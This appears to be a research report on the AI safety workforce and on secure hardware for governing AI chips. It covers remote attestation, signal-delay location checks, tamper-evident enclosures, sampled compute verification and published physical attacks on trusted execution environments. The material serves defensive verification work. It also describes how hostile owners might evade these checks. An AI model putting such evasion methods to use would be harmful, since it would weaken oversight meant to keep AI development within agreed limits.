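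A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the ranking for frontier developers, because the team considered managers its most important hire at the time and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. One of the report's authors replied that the two views were compatible, since each manager allows an employer to hire five to ten more iterators. An employer can therefore need managers most urgently and still need more iterators than managers. The author estimated that a manager is responsible for about half of her team's output, which makes her worth 2.5 to 5 researchers if the employer could not have hired them without her.

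The interviews are more than two years old, and interviewees disagreed on how needs would change. The findings are also rankings, so they don't show how many connectors, iterators or amplifiers the field has.

### Operations, grantmaking and research management

Research managers, the clearest example of amplifiers, help researchers plan projects, deal with problems in a team and find the right people to talk to. A good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding scientist. Several growing organisations told yams and colleagues that they wanted people with strong social skills and some knowledge of AI safety, because candidates with strong views on research were often worse at compromise.

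Operations staff handle contracts, pay, recruitment, offices and events. RAND's *Center on AI, Security, and Technology Staff* lists at least three people in operations posts among the leadership of the Center, a research group inside the American think tank. One is responsible for talent, and another for people, events and finance. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers who have never worked in AI safety, but running a research programme takes more knowledge of the field. A vacancy for a head of operations can stop an organisation from hiring researchers, because nobody is free to recruit them or set up their contracts.

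Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive philanthropic money, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average. Hazell says these grantmakers are so short of time that good proposals go unfunded. Their numbers are growing. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Many grantmakers are new to the field, and Hazell joined Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school.

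### Turnover

The three inactive organisations on McAleese's technical list all stopped their research in 2024 and account for 4% of the list's FTEs. The real proportion is probably higher, because organisations that closed years ago are harder to find than those still hiring.

Some of their researchers stayed in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, turned from research to advocacy and is now on McAleese's non-technical list with 5 FTEs. Sam Bowman, who led New York University's now-closed alignment group, works at Anthropic.

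Frontier developers have also dissolved safety teams. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI said it was moving the remaining members into its other research groups so that safety would be part of all their work. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products, and continued his safety research at Anthropic, which he joined within weeks. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI, and the team's head, Miles Brundage, left.

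Dissolving a safety team doesn't necessarily reduce a company's number of safety researchers, since the team's members may continue the same work elsewhere in the company and new people may join them. Anthropic's interpretability team was hiring in the spring of 2024, while OpenAI's Superalignment team was losing its leaders. In 2026, the developers would not give Olson even a current headcount. Without figures for how many researchers join and leave, outsiders can't calculate turnover or test OpenAI's account.

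Turnover in government has been easier to observe. CAISI has a few dozen staff, so even a handful of departures is a serious loss. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, a decision that Transformer links partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. By November other staff had left too, and the centre, which had been renamed, still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are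 Reporting* (2026).

AISI has changed less, but it has an interim director, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the move to personal circumstances and says she will remain as vice-chair. The government is also disbanding the department AISI belongs to. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes about 12 months and asked for assurances that the institute would not lose momentum.

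## How many people work on secure hardware for AI?

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of the engineers who work on secure hardware for AI. The closest figures cover related groups. In mid-2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 10 to 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on compute governance, which uses access to computing power to regulate AI, and that another 3 to 12 worked on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware. Chaver's estimate of 40 to 60 FTEs covers the security of AI infrastructure in general, so it may include people who don't work on chips.

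The alternative is to start with a larger group that somebody has counted and narrow it down. Most people who secure AI chips are hardware-security specialists, and most of those specialists belong to the chip-design workforce. Of these three groups, only chip designers have been counted in published figures, which differ by a factor of three.

### Chip designers

The world had about 187,000 chip design engineers in 2021, according to *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022), a report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. About 60,000 were in the United States and 35,000 in India. BCG mostly counted public LinkedIn profiles at the leading chip companies and at device makers that design their own chips, and added government data for China, India and Taiwan. It warned that the numbers might be too low because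 the public data are incomplete.

Entrepreneur India's *Why Design Is At The Centre Of India’s Chip Ambition* implies a much larger total. It says India has 100,000 to 125,000 chip design workers, or 20% of the world's, which would mean 500,000 to 625,000 worldwide. Digital India's *India has emerged as a global hub for semiconductor design and R&D*, a government page, also puts India's share at nearly 20%, and BCG's figures give 19% (35,000 of 187,000). Entrepreneur India's higher count may include people who write software for chips, or engineers at outsourcing firms, whom BCG would miss if it looked only at leading chip companies.

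Estimates for the United States are closer together. BCG's 60,000 covers only engineers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023), with analysis by the consultancy Oxford Economics, gives 100,000 people in chip design at the start of 2023, plus 9,000 who develop design software. This count includes managers, administrators and sales staff, who make up 26% of the American chip industry. If the share is the same in design, about 74,000 of the 100,000 have technical jobs. Oxford Economics reached the 100,000 by taking its estimate for 2020, which was 92,000, and adjusting it for the industry's growth.

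Official statistics don't show how many people design chips. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Hardware Engineers* lists 76,800 jobs for 2024, but that occupation includes people who design, develop or test any kind of computer equipment. Some chip designers probably fall under a separate occupation, electronics engineers, which had 95,900 people in the same year according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The two occupations total 172,700 people, nearly three times BCG's figure.

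The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, which the White House published in January 2025, counts degrees instead of jobs. The Council sorted 2,320 academic fields by relevance to AI and judged 154 relevant to either software or hardware. It chose degrees because people who currently do other work can move into AI. From 2015 to 2022, hardware-relevant bachelor's degrees grew by 2.7% a year and PhDs by 1.5%, while master's degrees fell by 0.3%. Software-relevant bachelor's degrees grew by 8.2% a year, PhDs by 2.9% and master's degrees by 8.5%.

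The pool of possible hardware recruits is therefore growing slowly, but the Council defines hardware too broadly to show how many of them could design a chip. Its definition includes fabrication, assembly and data centres. A degree in chemical engineering counts as directly relevant, and one in welding technology as indirectly relevant.

### Projected shortages of chip workers

BCG expected about 3,300 people a year to join the American design workforce and 2,650 to leave it, mostly by retiring. At that rate, the workforce would grow by about 1% a year and reach 66,000 in 2030. BCG said the country would need 89,000, which is 23,000 more.

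BCG thought American companies would need 89,000 engineers to keep 46% of world chip sales, but it expected their share to fall to 36% by 2030. With fewer sales, they would presumably need fewer engineers, so this shortfall is not a forecast of vacancies. The Semiconductor Industry Association has an interest in the result, since it used the projected shortage to argue for public money.

Newer projections are larger but mostly concern factories. *Chipping Away* predicted that 67,000 of about 115,000 new American chip jobs could go unfilled by 2030, with technicians making up 39% of the gap. A 2026 analysis by McKinsey and two industry training bodies projects a shortfall roughly twice as large. According to In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, the industry will need 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers,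 and will be 127,000 to 157,000 short. The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* reports that about 74% of the demand is for jobs related to manufacturing. That leaves at most 49,000 jobs for design and everything else.

The trade body SEMI projects that the chip industry will need about one million more skilled workers worldwide by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*, but this figure doesn't separate designers from factory staff. CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from September 2026, examines job postings at 31 employers in detail but excludes design from its scope.

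Recent employment figures are a reason to treat all these forecasts with caution. According to Amtec's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), a staffing firm's compilation of official data, 368,400 people were making chips and other electronic components in the United States in March 2026. That is 8% below the peak of about 401,000 in 2023, when *Chipping Away* predicted steady growth. The comparison is imperfect because the official category includes components other than chips and excludes many designers.

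A shortage of chip designers matters for secure hardware mainly because it makes them more expensive to recruit. It doesn't show whether the country lacks security specialists, who could be scarce even if other designers were plentiful.

### Hardware-security specialists

Government statisticians classify engineers by what they make, so they don't count security engineers separately. An engineer who designs a root of trust would normally have the same occupation code as one who designs the part of a laptop chip that handles memory. Someone whose job is breaking into chips might be counted as an information-security analyst, and a professor who does the same might be counted as a university teacher. Even in manufacturing, CSET found job postings for 85 different occupations.

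Security is also only part of many people's jobs. BCG noted that closer scrutiny was leading chip designers to emphasize secure modules and encryption more. If a designer spends one day a week on such a module, no official source would record that time.

The best substitutes are membership lists and conference records. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is the main professional body for cryptographers. It runs the Conference on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems (CHES), where researchers present ways to build and break devices that hold secret keys. The International Symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust (HOST) has a wider scope, including malicious circuits hidden in a chip and counterfeit parts. Each proxy has different errors:

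| Proxy | People it wrongly includes | People it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IACR membership | Cryptographers who work on mathematics or software | Engineers who work on tampering, counterfeits or secure chip design and have no reason to join |
| Attendance at CHES or HOST | Exhibitors and visitors from neighbouring fields | Specialists who did not travel that year |
| Distinct authors at CHES and HOST | Co-authors of a single paper who have since left the field | Most company engineers, whose work stays confidential |

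IACR membership probably overcounts hardware researchers severalfold, because hardware is only one branch of cryptology, yet it can still miss most of the engineers in industry. Conference attendance is closer to the right group but varies with location, since a conference near a cluster of chip companies will draw local engineers who would not travel overseas for it. Adding up attendance also double-counts anyone who goes to both events, unless someone compares the lists.

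Counting distinct authors is the most reliable of the three methods for academic research and the least reliable for industry. Counting over one year misses researchers who didn't publish that year, while counting over ten years includes doctoral students who left the field long ago. Three years might be a reasonable compromise.

The overlap between the two conferences could give a better estimate than either alone. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark some, release them and see how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1,000 people published at CHES over three years and 800 at HOST, with 100 on both lists. HOST would then have caught 10% of the CHES authors. If it had caught 10% of everyone in the field, the field would have

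1,000 × 800 / 100 = 8,000 people

That would probably be too high, because CHES leans towards cryptography and HOST towards making and testing chips, so the overlap is smaller than if both drew evenly on one community. The method also misses people who never publish.

Without such a count, any range for this group relies on a guess about what share of designers specialise in security. Taking 1% of BCG's 187,000 gives about 1,900 people worldwide, while taking 5% of the highest Indian-based figure, 625,000, gives about 31,000. No source supports either percentage, so the range is only illustrative. The true number could be outside it if companies spread security work thinly across ordinary design teams.

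### People who work on hardware-enabled mechanisms

Few people have a public record of work on hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has ten authors and is based on an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. One of the ten, James Petrie, also wrote the study of flexible guarantees with Onni Aarne. The ten authors recommend three overviews of other options, two of which add at least Anka Reuel, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart to the count. The total is at least 14 people.

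This count is a minimum for people who have published. It leaves out co-authors whom citations shorten to "et al.", and engineers who build prototypes without writing papers. But many of the named authors probably work on the subject only part of the time. If each of the 14 spent a third of a working year on it, the low end of the average implied by Chaver's figures, they would amount to about 5 full-time equivalents.

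The known groups fall into five types:

| Type | Examples | Main output | Public headcount for this work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | RAND, CNAS, CSET, Center for Strategic and International Studies | Policy reports and advice | None |
| University laboratories | Hardware-security researchers such as Aydin Aysu and Ankur Srivastava | Technical research, including attacks and defences | Named authors only |
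| Non-profits | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research on verifying agreements | Named authors only |
| Start-ups | Lucid Computing | Products, such as location checks | None |
| Chip vendors | Nvidia | Security features in chips and their software | None |

The four think tanks come from 80,000 Hours' list of employers in compute governance generally, so only some of their staff will have worked on mechanisms inside chips. A think tank may also employ people who could build hardware. Gabriel Kulp, for instance, was a policy fellow at RAND when he worked on the paper about mechanisms, and several of his co-authors are engineers.

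Even so, most of the publicly visible work seems to be writing. 80,000 Hours says research is the most common role for hardware experts in the field, and describes it as investigating mechanisms, interviewing specialists, writing policy briefs and advising other researchers. Building prototypes is just one of many items on its list of useful work. O'Gara and colleagues mainly assess what might be feasible and list open questions, including how to stop well-resourced attackers from tampering with a chip. Engineers will have to answer many of these questions by building devices and trying to break them.

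80,000 Hours gives only one estimate of the field's size, and it is informal. Its author asked some people, added up those he knew of and allowed for some uncertainty at the upper end. The estimate covers only people focused on existential risk. It is more than three years old, and government interest has grown since then.

These figures give a rough upper limit of 100 FTEs outside the chip vendors. Compute governance had 20 FTEs in mid-2023 and would have about 40 by October 2026 if it grew by 25% a year, about as fast as technical safety research. The other 60 are the top of Chaver's range. The total is almost certainly too high, because some people belong to both groups and many in each work on something other than hardware-enabled mechanisms. If everyone in compute governance wrote policy and everyone in Chaver's range built things, 60 of the 100 would be builders. The true number of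 builders is probably much lower, since Chaver's range also covers security that involves no new hardware.

### The three layers together

The figures below are worldwide unless otherwise stated. Those marked "own arithmetic" do not appear in any source, and the two for security specialists depend on assumed percentages.

| Layer | Lower bound | Upper bound | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | 187,000 people | 625,000 people | BCG's count for 2021; own arithmetic from the Indian workforce and India's 20% share |
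| Chip designers in the United States | 60,000 people | 100,000 people | BCG's engineers in 2021; Oxford Economics' total for 2023, which includes support staff |
| Hardware-security specialists | About 1,900 people | About 31,000 people | Own arithmetic: 1% of the lower worldwide figure and 5% of the higher one |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI, outside chip vendors | About 5 FTEs | About 100 FTEs | Own arithmetic: 14 named authors at a third of their time; Chaver's upper figure plus compute governance with growth |
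| Hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI, inside chip vendors | Unknown | Unknown | No public figures |

The layers aren't strict subsets of one another. Most policy researchers in the AI row aren't chip designers, and a workforce count made from company profiles may miss academic specialists in hardware security. The bounds for hardware-enabled mechanisms are also in FTEs, while the others are headcounts, so dividing one row by another would give a misleading percentage.

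Outside vendors, the number of people working on secure hardware specifically for AI seems more likely to be a few dozen full-time equivalents (FTEs) than far fewer or far more. McAleese counted 604 FTEs in technical safety research. Errors in either count could not explain so large a difference unless the hardware count included vendors.

### What the chip vendors could disclose

Chip vendors could easily employ more people on secure hardware for AI than all the other groups together. Companies headquartered in the United States had about 94,000 design engineers in 2021, by BCG's count. If 1% of them specialised in security and only a tenth of those worked on AI chips, that would be 94 people, which is close to the upper limit for everybody outside the vendors. Staff who write the chips' built-in software would add to the total.

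It is also unclear which of them should count. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some mechanisms may need no new chip design, because a software update could use existing features such as secure boot, which checks that a device starts only with approved software. An engineer who maintains secure boot for a vendor's commercial customers may be doing most of the work that a location check requires without having heard of hardware-enabled mechanisms. Nvidia might have a handful of relevant staff under a strict definition and several hundred under a broad one.

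Few companies design advanced AI chips, and Nvidia is by far the largest, so a few disclosures would answer most of the question. Each company would need to state, for a given date, how many FTEs work on the security of its data-centre AI chips, including contractors and software staff, and how many of those work on features that let someone other than a chip's owner monitor or limit its use. Both numbers are needed because the first alone would not show outsiders how many people work on verification for governments rather than protection for customers, and the second alone would leave out the larger pool of engineers who could move to verification quickly.

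Vendors might reasonably refuse, because a detailed breakdown could help competitors recruit their specialists or help attackers identify the least protected products. They could avoid both problems by giving their figures in confidence to a statistics agency or an auditor, which would publish only the total.

Until then, outsiders could search job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles for terms such as "root of trust" and "attestation". CSET's study of manufacturing shows that chip companies' job postings contain enough detail to compare skills. But advertisements mostly measure hiring, so a stable team of 200 might advertise less than a new team of ten. Profiles would better indicate how many people currently do this work, although Glass.ai's attempt to count safety staff at frontier developers suggests that the companies would call any such figure too low.

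## Which skills from chip design and cryptography carry over to secure AI hardware?

Engineers already know how to build most of the parts that a hardware-enabled mechanism needs. Phone makers design chips that run only approved software, cloud companies check remotely what a server is running, and payment terminal makers build devices that erase their secret keys when somebody opens the case. People who do this work could move to AI hardware fairly easily. Three things would be new to them: the owner of an AI chip may be the attacker, the chip runs much hotter and faster than the devices they usually protect, and rival states may have to trust the same design.

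Building the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a design by Petrie and Aarne, requires almost all of the relevant skills. The design adds two parts to an AI accelerator, a chip used to train and run AI models. The guarantee processor is a small chip that monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. The secure enclosure is a barrier that prevents or reveals tampering with the hardware. If the work complies, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that the developer can show to an inspector.

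A manufacturer could build the guarantee processor into the accelerator itself, where it would be hardest to tamper with. But Petrie and Aarne estimated that such chips would take about four to eight years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. They preferred to modify the network interface controller, a separate component that connects accelerators to the wider data centre. It handles the data that pass between servers, and companies other than the accelerator's designer can make it. They divided the development into four projects:

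| Project | Main skills | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Hardware engineering, hardware security, data-centre operations | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Chip design and chip analysis | 12–44 |
| Reliable record of each computation | Applied mathematics, firmware engineering | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of the rules | Computer science, mathematics | 14 or more |

The projects would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, or more, not counting the work of combining the parts. The last two account for at least 38 person-years, so about 40% to 75% of the work would go to people who don't design chips. These are rough estimates for devices that nobody had built.

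### Secure boot and firmware

Phones and servers have had roots of trust for years. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk dates Apple's Secure Enclave to the iPhone 5s in 2013 and the first protected areas inside Intel's processors to 2015. Secure boot rejects firmware (the low-level code that controls the hardware) unless the manufacturer has signed it. Rollback protection also rejects old versions, which may be genuine but have known flaws. Chip designers build the circuits for these checks, while firmware engineers write the code and manage the signing keys.

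This experience transfers almost directly to licences for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which a regulator signs a digital licence for a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence contains its device number, and rejects any licence with a serial number lower than the last one it used. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of its processors.

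Much of the detailed work would also be familiar to chip designers. For example, a chip must keep a record of how much of its allowance it has used, even if the owner cuts the power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every calculation and wears out if written to often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count periodically, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save when the power fails.

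Firmware engineers would have more to learn about updates. A phone accepts any update that its manufacturer has signed, whereas a flexHEG device might require signatures from, say, four of six governments, so that no single government could change the rules. Counting signatures takes a few lines of code, but it is much harder to decide what should happen if the governments stop cooperating. A basic set of rules that nobody can revoke would protect owners from a sudden shutdown, but nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the owners' help.

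Petrie and Aarne note that people with physical access can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing a chip's power supply, although designers know several defences, such as repeating important checks. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how well existing secure boot would protect a licensing scheme.

### Remote attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running, which a distant party can check. Cloud companies use it for confidential computing, in which they run a customer's program in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of the processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change.

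Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that an accelerator in another country is running approved monitoring software. The exchange has four steps:

1. **Challenge.** The inspector's computer sends a random number that it has never used before. The reply has to include this number, so the owner can't record an honest reply today and send it again next month. Cryptographers who design protocols know how to make the number unpredictable and tie it to one conversation.
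2. **Measurement.** The device calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. Firmware engineers decide what the device measures and in what order. If they leave something out, an attacker can hide code there.
3. **Signature.** The root of trust uses its private key to sign the random number and the hashes together. Chip designers store the key where software can't read it, and side-channel specialists make sure that it doesn't leak while the chip is using it.
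4. **Verification.** The inspector checks that the signature matches the public key on record for that chip, that the random number is the one she sent, and that the hashes match her list of approved software. Cloud-security engineers run such checks and keep the records of keys and software up to date.

In symbols, the device returns

signature = Sign(private key, random number + hash of the software)

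Anyone with the public key can check this, but only a holder of the private key can produce it.

Commercial AI chips already support all four steps. Nvidia fuses a private key into each Blackwell chip during manufacture. Nvidia's verification service checks signed evidence from the accelerator and the server's main processor against a reference record before the protected program receives any secrets. Intel (2026) has added Nvidia's chips to its own attestation service, so a customer can check the main processor and the accelerators in one process.

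A valid attestation report shows which software the device loaded, but not whether that software has flaws or whether the owner has other chips. Nvidia's Blackwell servers can protect a computation across up to eight accelerators, but frontier developers train models on more than 100,000. O'Gara and colleagues list combining reports from many chips as a research topic, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that attestation on accelerators needs more research and development before governments could rely on it.

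### Location checks by signal delay

An inspector who times the reply to a challenge also learns something about the chip's location. A server in a known place, which researchers call a landmark, sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km. Only the 1,500 km limit is certain, because the owner might use a radio or satellite link for part of the route.

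Timing a chip's replies would have helped in the smuggling case from Malaysia. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply that reached a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds could not have come from a chip in mainland China. A reply after 30 milliseconds would prove little, since it might come from China or from a congested network in Malaysia. Regulators could assume the worst about slow replies, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, but honest owners with poor connections would then face false accusations.

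Several professions would contribute to verifying a chip's location from network delays. Network engineers have long measured how internet delays vary with distance, routing and congestion, and know how to estimate position by combining measurements from several landmarks, which are servers at known locations. Firmware engineers would need to make the chip sign its replies quickly and predictably, because each extra millisecond adds 150 km to its maximum possible distance from a landmark. Cryptographers have designed protocols that still work if attackers control some of the landmarks.

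Timing-based location checks fail if the owner can copy the chip's private key, because he could ship the chip abroad and leave a second device in Malaysia to answer the challenges. The checks therefore depend on hardware security as much as on timing.

O'Gara and colleagues also leave open how accurate the estimates would be near countries under export controls, whether the system could handle millions of chips, and how to include data centres kept offline for security. Satellite signals could help near borders. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake, but some newer satellite services authenticate theirs. Chip owners would have to install antennas, and perhaps a secure clock, to use these services.

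### Enclosures that detect tampering

Payment terminals and hardware security modules (devices that store keys for banks and other organisations) have to stay secure even when held by people who may want to open them. Their makers employ mechanical and electronic engineers who specialise in detecting intrusion. These engineers often embed a fine conductive track in the walls of the case and have the device measure the track's resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall changes the measurement, so the device erases its keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when somebody unplugs the device.

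Another method derives the secret key from the enclosure itself. Tiny manufacturing variations give each enclosure slightly different electrical properties, from which a circuit can calculate the key. Damaging the enclosure destroys the key. This method needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne think it may need to be combined with sensors that react within milliseconds.

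The best commercial products are hard to break into. In April 2025 only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American government standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably compromise the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

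O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-respondent devices, which act when they detect an attack, from tamper-evident ones, which only make an attack easy for an inspector to notice. Tamper-evident devices may be enough for an inspector. Seals and cameras like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear material could make a data centre tamper-evident quite quickly. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated, but an owner would find it hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

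Tamper response is harder for an AI chip than for a payment terminal. A payment terminal can erase the keys a thief wants, but someone who breaks the rules on an AI chip wants its computing power, which remains after the keys are erased. Designers could make the chip depend on information that it deletes when under attack, such as the settings it needs to communicate with other components. They could also make the chip physically destroy itself, for instance with a voltage surge. Engineers from the payments industry have little reason to know how to do that safely in a building full of expensive equipment.

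### Circuit design, verification and side channels

The guarantee processor is an ordinary chip-design project in many respects. Designers must provide secure memory, a random number generator, a reliable clock and encryption circuits. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from existing open-source designs, such as OpenTitan, a root of trust. The processor should ideally be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, so it can check a sample of the results.

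Verification engineers, who test whether a circuit meets its specification, would also find much of the work familiar. Some use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design has a property for every possible input. This is much more practical for a small security module than for a whole accelerator, which is one reason to keep the guarantee processor simple. Nvidia appears to have used formal verification for security code on the small control processors inside its chips. Most verification engineers would mainly have to adjust to looking for ways somebody could deliberately cause an error, as well as ordinary design mistakes.

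Designers at chip vendors would have opportunities that outsiders lack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks throughout an accelerator, each of which would stop part of the chip from working without authorisation, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. The proposal is compatible with existing design processes, but it would need a lot of help from a leading accelerator designer and would take years to reach data centres.

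Side-channel specialists come mostly from the smart-card industry, testing laboratories and universities. They measure a device's power use or emissions while it handles a secret key, look for patterns that depend on the key, and redesign the circuit to hide those patterns. Attackers have recently improved their methods with machine learning, so this work needs constant revision.

Measuring a chip's power use can reveal something about a cryptographic key, and the same skill may help an inspector tell whether an accelerator is training a model or doing something else. An early flexHEG prototype takes detailed power measurements for this purpose. However, an owner could try to disguise the pattern with irrelevant calculations, and O'Gara and colleagues regard resistance to such tricks as an open problem.

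Encryption on an AI chip also has to be fast. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a common encryption method takes about 75 operations per byte. An Nvidia H100 exchanges up to 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips, and encrypting that data would take about 68 trillion operations a second, or 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. Engineers who design encryption circuits for network cards and storage drives know how to reduce this load with dedicated hardware, but they rarely work at such speeds.

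### Proving what a chip computed

A rule might limit the number of calculations in a training run or require a developer to run certain safety tests, and a list of the software that a chip loaded is not enough to check compliance. Cryptographers can prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but producing the proof generally takes far more computing than the original task, so the method is impractical for a whole frontier training run.

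Petrie and Aarne propose random checks instead. The developer's system declares every operation, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample. If a fraction f of the declarations are false and the processor checks n of them, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the operations are false, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the training run is. If only one in a million is false, the same chance requires about three million checks. This calculation assumes that the owner can neither predict which operations the processor will check nor feed it false data. Physical security and good random numbers therefore matter even for this mostly mathematical task.

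Counting operations across many chips is also difficult because some can be counted twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each adds the other's total to its own, the first will record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each device keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data.

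A developer might also save a partly trained model when it reaches the limit and present it as outside data for a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay before such data can enter the system. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, the developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

Machine-learning engineers who divide training runs among thousands of chips understand these patterns better than most cryptographers. Engineers who write compilers, which translate programs into chip instructions, know how to describe a computation precisely enough to check it. Petrie and Aarne consider a working system of this kind the most significant breakthrough their programme could deliver, and say it requires substantial research. O'Gara and colleagues also leave open how to verify training data when only some of the chips in a cluster receive the data.

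### Physical attacks on commercial products

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments that requires physical access to the server. They could read data that current Intel and AMD server processors are supposed to keep encrypted. According to SecurityWeek, they also broke attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, which relies on the protected environment in the server's main processor. Two earlier attacks had worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

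The vendors did not dispute the results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel thanks the researchers and repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD also declined to fix a weakness that researchers from Leuven, Lübeck, Birmingham and elsewhere reported separately (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*).

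Software attacks get a different response. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that a server's operator could exploit through its management software, and AMD released fixes for it. AMD has also made an exception for a physical attack. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in August 2026, says that an attacker with physical access might be able to run code on AMD's security processor. AMD considered this outside its threat model (the list of attackers and attacks that a product should withstand) but had begun to release fixes in November 2025.

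The vendors' position is reasonable for cloud computing, because a large cloud company has a reputation to protect and can control who enters its data centres. The position is much less suitable for verifying an agreement between states, because the owner can open the servers at any time. Engineers who work on confidential computing could therefore apply their knowledge of attestation to AI verification, but not the products themselves.

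### What does not carry over

#### A hostile owner

Most commercial security engineers protect an owner from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues describe attackers who spend heavily, some of whom want to avoid discovery and some of whom don't care who finds out. A state that had decided to leave an agreement might belong to the second group. It could keep thousands of chips for years, damage some of them in experiments, and use what it learned on the rest. Electron microscopes and other laboratory equipment are also becoming cheaper.

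One successful attack could be worth much more than a stolen bank card. For instance, if a rule limited the number of chips in a cluster, a few compromised devices could pass results between clusters that were supposed to be separate. Engineers would have to design the whole system to withstand the failure of some devices. The short working life of AI chips, about three years, would help somewhat, since each new generation can correct known weaknesses and force attackers to start again.

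#### Heat, speed and repairs

Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power. An Nvidia B200 chip can produce 1,200 watts of heat, and an enclosure for it needs to let that heat out without giving an attacker access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or using a sealed liquid loop that releases its heat at the enclosure wall. Cooling engineers and security engineers would have to design the enclosure together.

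Technicians also need to replace chips that break. A larger enclosure is easier to fit around existing equipment, but contains more parts that could fail and gives an attacker access to more chips at once. False alarms are another problem. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 raised one false alarm every ten years, the operator would have 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day. That might be acceptable if each alarm only called for an inspection, but not if it destroyed the chip.

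#### A design that rivals can trust

Manufacturers of secure hardware often keep their defences secret to make attacks harder. That would not work between rival states, which would want to check the design for back doors. Cryptographers are used to this constraint, because they expect a good cipher to remain secure even when everybody knows how it works. People who design physical enclosures have much less experience with it.

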